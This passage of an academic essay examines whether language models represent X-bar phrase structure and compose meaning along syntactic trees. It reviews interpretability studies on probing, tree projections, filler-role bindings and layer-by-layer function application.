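This reading has a serious weakness when applied to X-bar theory. Kornai and Pullum's theorem about silent heads implies that a model that accepts the right strings fits an X-bar grammar almost automatically, along with many other grammars. Describing the model with an X-bar grammar is informative only if the description also covers how the model groups words in tasks such as deletion, and even then the grouping does not reveal heads.

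The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accepted in 1988 that a neural network could implement a classical system of structured symbols. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that they did not explain how to recognise such an implementation, and proposes tests based on Fodor's criteria for concepts. The networks it tested passed several of the tests but failed those about causality. A probe can therefore find the expected information in a network even when that information plays the wrong causal role.

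### One cause for many phrases

Another criterion comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who holds that someone tacitly knows a rule if a single underlying state explains all the cases the rule covers. If two people accept exactly the same sentences, one because of a general rule and the other because of a list of separate habits, only the first tacitly knows the rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses this account to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge.

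This criterion is unusually well suited to X-bar theory's claim that all categories share one plan. A model that used a single mechanism for the complements of verbs and nouns would have something like the schema, even if it stored no symbol for N' or V', whereas one with unrelated mechanisms would have only the equivalent of the old separate rules.

An intervention could test whether a model uses a shared mechanism to distinguish complements from adjuncts across verbs, nouns and adjectives, or a separate one for each. Researchers could find the components that the model needs to make this distinction for verbs, disable them, and test the model on nouns and adjectives. If it could no longer distinguish "the attack on Rome" from "the attack on Sunday", while its performance on unrelated tasks stayed the same, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism. If only its performance on verbs dropped,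 separate mechanisms would be more likely.

A shared mechanism for complements would not be enough to show that a model represents bar levels, because the model could treat complements as a labelled kind of dependent without placing them lower in the phrase. A test for bar levels would have to change the order of combination. In "student of physics with long hair", the intervention would need to remove the unit "student of physics" while keeping the links from "student" to "of physics" and "with long hair". Suppose the model could still report what the student studies and what hair the student has, but no longer interpreted "one" as "student of physics" in a following phrase such as "the one with short hair". This would show that the unit had a function beyond the two links.

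## Would X-bar structure explain how a model composes meaning?

Showing that a model uses the unit "student of physics" would still leave open what the unit is for. In linguistics, its main job is to build meaning. Formal semantics, which describes meanings with logic and set theory, computes the meaning of each phrase from the meanings of its parts. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, state the condition that the logician Richard Montague set in 1970:

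```
m(phrase)  =  φ( m(left part), m(right part) )
```

Here m gives the meaning of an expression, φ combines two meanings, and the tree determines which parts combine. An X-bar tree would explain how a model composes meaning only if the model computed something like φ at the nodes of that tree.

### Applying and intersecting

Suppose there are only three people:

| | Studies | Hair |
|---|---|---|
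| Ana | physics | long |
| Ben | physics | short |
| Cleo | law | long |

In "student of physics", the noun "student" stands for a function that takes a subject and returns the set of people who study it. The preposition "of" adds no meaning here. The phrase "with long hair" stands for a set of people.

```
student(physics)                    =  {Ana, Ben}
with long hair                      =  {Ana, Cleo}
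student of physics with long hair   =  {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Cleo}  =  {Ana}
the student of physics
  with long hair                    =  the only member of {Ana}  =  Ana
```

The head applies to its complement to give a set with no open place, so a second complement such as "of law" has nothing to fill. The adjunct's set intersects with the set for the phrase it modifies to give another set, so more adjuncts can follow. The complement has to come first because "student" alone is a function from subjects of study to sets of people, and an adjunct can intersect only with a set. This order is stated as a rule in X-bar theory, but in semantics it follows from the kinds of meaning involved.

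Many modifiers do more than intersect. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, list five types:

| Type | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | a car that is red |
| Subsective | large ant | an ant that is large for an ant |
| Relational | electric car | a car powered by electricity |
| Modal | alleged thief | someone alleged to be a thief |
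| Privative | toy gun | something that looks like a gun but is not one |

A large ant is a small animal, so "large ant" can't mean the intersection of the set of ants with a fixed set of large things. "Large" has to take the meaning of "ant" as its input. In such cases the adjunct acts as the function and the head as its argument, the reverse of what happens with a complement.

### What a model would have to show

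A model that composed meaning along an X-bar tree would need a vector for each phrase, including "student of physics". It would have to compute that vector from the vectors of the parts, with one operation for complements and another for adjuncts. Mohr and colleagues' definition turns this into a measurement. If f gives the vector of an expression, the model supports a type of modification when some operation Φ keeps this error small:

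```
‖ f(phrase) − Φ( f(modifier), f(head) ) ‖
```

A researcher could fit one composition function Φ to phrases with complements and another to phrases with adjuncts, then apply each to the other kind of phrase. If the error on new phrases rose sharply after this swap, the model would compose the two kinds of phrase differently. The phrases must be new because Φ could otherwise be a lookup table, which reproduces any finite list of phrase vectors perfectly.

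How a study defines the phrase vector can also determine the result in advance. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) trains a small network for each modifier to predict the vector of the composed phrase, defined as the average of the modifier's vector and the vector of the expression it modifies. A network can learn to average two vectors whether or not the language model composes anything.

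### Does the head's vector carry the phrase?

In X-bar theory, the head determines the phrase's category. A stronger hypothesis is that the head's vector comes to hold the meaning of the whole phrase. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested this hypothesis on BERT, RoBERTa and three related models. It compared the head word's vector with the average vector of the phrase's words, the average vector of all tokens, and the vectors of two special tokens that mark the boundaries of the input.

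The first measure was similarity, which people had rated from 0 to 1 for 3,345 pairs of phrases. They gave "average person" and "ordinary citizen" 0.724. The two averages matched these ratings best when the models received the phrases alone. The head word's vector did worse, though its correlation with the ratings was clearly above zero.

Similar phrases often share words, so a vector that only recorded the words would also do well. To remove this cue, Yu and Ettinger kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. Many correlations fell to about zero. They rose when the phrases appeared in full sentences, but stayed below 0.3 in every model. In a second task, a classifier had to recognise paraphrases among pairs that shared exactly half their words. Its best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

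The drop shows that these vectors mostly record which words a phrase contains, but it is weaker evidence about heads. Reversing "law school" makes "law" the head instead of "school", and the same switch happens in every noun pair of this kind. Yet people rated the similarity of "law school" and "school law" at 0.382, and that of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812. Correctly marked heads alone would give a model no basis for predicting that difference.

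Yu and Ettinger also had no annotated heads, so they treated the last word as the head. This works for "law school" but not for "are crucial", one of their paraphrase examples, where X-bar theory makes the verb the head. The main similarity test used only two-word phrases, so it could not include "student of physics".

The head's vector did better on one test. "Ran" means different things in "the horse ran" and "the color ran", so the vector of "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve". BERT and DistilBERT did well using only the vector at "ran", so that vector contained some information from the noun. But the test has only 16 comparisons, and "horse" is associated with "gallop" even without a verb.

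### Where a left-to-right model can store a phrase

Those five models can draw on words on both sides of the head. A decoder-only model cannot, and this determines where it could first have a vector for each phrase:

| Phrase | Head | First token that can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| long hair | hair | hair |
| of physics | of | physics |
| student of physics | student | physics |
| with long hair | with | hair |
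| student of physics with long hair | student | hair |

The last token is the head only in "long hair". In the other phrases, the head of a decoder-only model's input cannot represent the whole phrase, whatever the model has learned, because the model processes the head before it reads the rest. In Japanese, where heads come last, the same architecture could store a phrase at its head. Finding this difference between the languages would therefore be evidence about reading direction, not about syntax.

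Names provide some evidence that decoder-only models gather phrases at the last token. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) took the hidden state at the end of a name such as "Eiffel Tower" and trained one extra vector that prompts the model to write the name out. From the hidden state alone, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences.

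Their example "City of Lights" has the form of "student of physics", with "City" as the head. The method read out little more than "City" from the head at any layer. From "Lights", it read out "City of Lights" in an early layer and "Paris" in the last ones. This pattern matches the table's prediction. But "City of Lights" probably appears many times in the model's training data, so the model may retrieve Paris for the whole string without combining a city with lights. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency mattered more than its length, which also suggests retrieval. An invented name like "City of Clocks" would be a better test of composition.

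The last token often holds only part of the information a model uses. When the model could also draw on the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of the names, so it had been getting much of the information from earlier tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports similar evidence. The researchers prevented the position that produces the answer from attending to a name, leaving it only the surrounding words. Those words generally did not store the name, but they helped later tokens find it. A description placed after the name could store it, but only if the description was true and closely associated with the person or thing.

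Models strongly combine some neighbouring tokens, such as the pieces of a single word, in early layers. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined words that Llama-2-7B splits into two tokens. Replacing the layer 1 attention output at the second token with the output from a different word closed 50.8% of the gap between the two words, compared with 6.2% for ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". But swapping "the" for "a" changes the meaning little, so the smaller figure may not apply to how a model combines "student" and "physics".

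### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Montague's condition requires that the parts determine the whole. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, checked how closely four models, BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, come to this. They collected 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, split each in two according to its tree, and predicted the vector of the whole from the vectors of the two parts. A weighted sum plus a constant vector worked best overall, better in most cases than a small neural network. For BERT's special opening token it was

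```
r(green eggs and ham)  =  12 r(green eggs)  +  20 r(and ham)  +  β
```

The predictions looked very accurate, partly because all vectors from these models point in similar directions. Liu and Neubig corrected for this by comparing each prediction with the vector of a random phrase, and the weighted sum was still usually the best method.

The weights do not match the position of the head. In every model, the right-hand part of a phrase tended to get more weight, although the head is on the left in "student of physics" and on the right in "long hair". The formula also has only one pair of weights for all phrases, so the study could not have detected any difference between complements and adjuncts.

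Predictability also had little to do with meaning. Three people rated about a thousand phrases, including idioms such as "gravy train", for how far the meaning follows from the parts. These ratings correlated with the accuracy of the prediction at 0.19 at best. When people thought one part contributed more to the meaning, the vector of the whole phrase was closer to that part in only 44 to 53% of cases. For example, a noble gas is a kind of gas, but RoBERTa placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas".

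Newer models, trained to produce one vector for a whole text, behave more regularly. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that adding the vectors of an adjective and a noun approximated the phrase's vector well in models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. In the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was closer to the vector for "red ball" than the vector for the sentence "ball is red-colored" was.

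Addition gives the same result in either order, and so does intersection, since the red things that are balls are also the balls that are red. Formal semantics would therefore lead us to expect addition to work for an intersective adjunct, as it did for "red ball", but it would also work if the model only recorded which words were present. With complements, swapping the nouns can change the meaning. "The teacher of a student" and "the student of a teacher" describe different people, but the sum of their word vectors is the same. If a model combined complements and adjuncts as semantics does, addition should work for adjuncts and fail for complements, but neither study compared the two.

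Mohr and colleagues come closest to showing that one model needs several operations. They built 4,000 pairs of noun phrases and paraphrases, and measured how often a sentence encoder ranked the right paraphrase first. They then trained the encoder further on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions:

| Modifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 33.2% | 40.3% |
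| Subsective | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| Relational | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| Modal | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Privative | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Mohr and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noun. The paraphrase of "red car" lies near other cars, so a vector close to the head is also close to the paraphrase. For "toy gun", a vector close to guns leads to the wrong answer. "Electric car" doesn't state how the car relates to electricity, and learning that synonyms are alike doesn't teach a model that relation.

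The fall for relational modifiers is large enough to take seriously, although it comes from a single training run. It suggests that training suited to intersection can damage a kind of meaning that depends on a relation, as the meaning of a complement does. But relational modifiers such as "electric" are still modifiers, and the collection contains no complements.

### How tree-like is the computation?

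Liu and Neubig took the tree from a treebank. Murty and colleagues let the model choose it. If a model computes phrases from the bottom up, its vectors for "red apples" should hardly depend on the rest of "red apples are delicious". The method uses this to find a tree:

1. Average the vectors of "red" and "apples" as the model computes them in the full sentence.
2. Block attention to the words outside "red apples", at least in the later layers, and average them again.
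3. Measure the distance between the two averages, and do the same for every other stretch of words.
4. Choose the tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance.

Murty and colleagues call the result a tree projection, which is unrelated to the projection of a head. They applied the method to small transformers trained on three tasks, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. During training, seven of eight encoders became more tree-like, and on two of the tasks the trees became closer to the correct ones. For two tasks, they also compared predictors of a model's accuracy on new combinations of words. The model's tree-likeness was a better predictor than its accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence.

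Training models to predict masked words, as BERT was trained, had less effect. Only two of five models became more tree-like, and no model's trees came closer to the correct ones. Because the training sets were small, the result may not hold for much larger language models. Still, it suggests that tree-like computation emerges more readily when the task requires the model to work out a nested meaning.

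The method would not work unchanged on decoder-only models, where the representations of "the", "the student" and "the student of" do not depend on the words that follow. Each would count as an ideal phrase, so the method would always produce a left-branching tree such as [[[the student] of] physics]. For bidirectional models, the trees show how words are grouped but not which word is the head of each phrase.

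### Fillers and roles

A model could also keep track of who did what without combining words into phrases. Adding up word vectors is not enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990: multiply the vector of each word, the filler, with a vector for its position, the role, and add the results. Take "cats" as (1, 2), "dogs" as (3, 1), "subject" as (1, 0) and "object" as (0, 1), and leave out the verb:

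```
cats as subject     dogs as object      sum

  1  0                0  3              1  3
  2  0        +       0  1         =    2  1
```

The first column of the sum is "cats" and the second is "dogs". Swapping the nouns swaps the columns, so the sum records which noun is the subject.

This idea has gained support as models have grown. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) found that such sums closely approximate what recurrent networks store about sequences, but warned that the usual training tasks for sentences may not produce robust structure. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019), Soulos, McCoy and colleagues used a method that learns the roles itself to analyze a network that turns simple commands into actions. Changing the network's vectors according to these roles changed its output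 as predicted. McCoy and colleagues, whose edits moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, have since found the same kind of structure in seven large language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences of the form "The actor will see the chef." They approximated the vector at the full stop, the first token that can draw on the whole sentence, as a sum of three vectors, each encoding a word (the filler) and its role. These sums accounted for over 60% of the variation in three large language models, and over 90% in models trained to produce sentence vectors. Zhang and McCoy also showed mathematically that a linear probe can recover a filler from such a sum. A probe that finds the subject would then succeed because the model stores words by role, without needing a tree.

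These roles again form a flat list, but the good fit does not rule out a verb phrase. The method learns the role vectors from scratch, and every sentence has the same shape, so renaming "object" as "complement of the verb" would not change the fit. Sentences of different shapes could distinguish a flat list from a tree. If the model used a tree, its role for an adjective inside a complement should be built from a role for adjectives and a role for complements. Roles built this way should also fit positions that the method had never seen.

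### Applying functions layer by layer

The clearest case of a head applying to its complement comes from research on reasoning. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They then asked questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each noun is a function from one person to another:

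```
instructor(Jennifer)            =  Robert
teacher(instructor(Jennifer))   =  teacher(Robert)
```

The models had to give the answer immediately, without writing down Robert's name. With enough training, they perfectly answered new questions with four nested nouns. This took 100 times as many training questions as the version with two nouns, or five times as many when the models learned the easier versions first.

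Yao and colleagues used linear probes to search for the intermediate people. The probes found all four at the last token before the answer, which comes after the whole question. Patching showed that the model relied on them in order. Replacing the information about the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1, while the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3 and the later ones in higher layers.

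These models compute the meaning of the inner phrase first and apply the next noun to the result, as Montague's condition requires. But the meanings of the nested phrases appear at successive layers of a single token, not at the heads or ends of the phrases, so a probe applied only to the tokens of "the instructor of Jennifer" would miss them.

Word order may be responsible, since "Jennifer" comes last and no noun can be applied to her before then. In "Jennifer's instructor's teacher" her name comes first, so the vector at "instructor" could already represent Robert. Comparing the two versions would show whether the models compute everything at the end even when they could start earlier, or only when the word order requires it.

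Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow with the depth of nesting if the attention weights do not depend on the person in the question. Some sets of relations need at least k/(8pdH) layers, where k is the number of steps, p the bits of precision, d the number of dimensions and H the number of attention heads per layer. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, this minimum is k divided by about 1.2 million, so the theorem sets no practical limit on any phrase a person would write. The evidence that each step takes more layers comes from their experiments, which used small models and artificial facts.

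### Trees without meaning, and meaning without trees

A model can contain good syntactic trees without using them to build meaning. Probes recover most dependency links from BERT-base, but its phrase vectors did poorly once Yu and Ettinger controlled for shared words. BERT may use those links for agreement or for predicting the category of a masked word. The contrast shows only that good trees do not guarantee good phrase vectors, because BERT may also compose meaning in a form that comparing phrase vectors cannot detect.

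Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) report a similar gap for meaning in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. They asked 12 models, for instance, whether "set a new record" implies "set a record", and whether a small elephant is a small animal. Linear classifiers could predict the right answers from the hidden states better than chance in every model, but the models' own answers varied widely. On the first task, Llama-2-7B scored 78.0 and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.0.

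That gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Three models score exactly 78.49 on the first task, and five score exactly 33.33 on the second. This would happen if these models gave the same answer to every question. If so, the task may measure how a model responds to a prompt more than what it understands. Dhar and colleagues also note that they did not test whether the models use the information that the classifiers found.

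The opposite case, meaning without phrase nodes, is easy to construct for the example phrase. Its meaning amounts to two conditions on one person:

```
x studies physics   and   x has long hair
```

A later token could attend to "student", "physics" and "hair" separately and collect both conditions. The model would need to represent that "physics" is what the student studies, which a labelled dependency link can express. No step requires a vector for "student of physics", and the order of the two conditions doesn't matter. So even if a model always interprets such phrases correctly, that isn't evidence that it represents an N'.

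Grouping matters more with words like "former". A former student of physics may now be a student of law. If "former" applied to "student" alone, the phrase would describe someone who is no longer a student of anything. The meaning follows from [former [student of physics]], a grouping that a dependency tree lacks. "Former student from Paris" allows both groupings, because "from Paris" is an adjunct. A flat structure, without the unit "student of physics", could also give the right meaning for the first phrase if "former" changed the relation "studies" into "used to study" before "physics" filled its open place.

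### X-bar theory as a source of predictions

X-bar theory could be useful to researchers even if no model stores X-bar trees. Combined with formal semantics, it predicts that swapping a head and its complement changes the meaning in a way that swapping two intersective adjuncts does not. It also predicts that whatever a model can infer about "a student of physics" should still hold after adding one, two or three such adjuncts, and that "former" should behave differently before "student of physics" than before "student from Paris". A list of word-to-word links with one label for everything attached to a noun makes none of these predictions, and studies of composition so far have mostly used word pairs that cannot test them.

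The argument against is that bar levels add little to the explanation. The predictions about complements come from treating nouns like "student" as functions, and they could also follow from a dependency tree with separate labels for complements and adjuncts. The X-bar template also encourages researchers to look for a phrase's meaning at its head, but in English a decoder-only model has to compute the meaning of most phrases elsewhere, and the models of Yao and colleagues did so outside the phrase.

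The case against using X-bar structure to explain how models compose meaning is currently stronger. The best-supported mechanisms, binding words to roles and applying functions layer by layer, don't need a vector at each X-bar node, and no experiment has yet found separate operations for complements and adjuncts. Using the X-bar template to choose which phrases to test has little downside, as long as the researcher also checks whether labelled dependencies would predict the same result.
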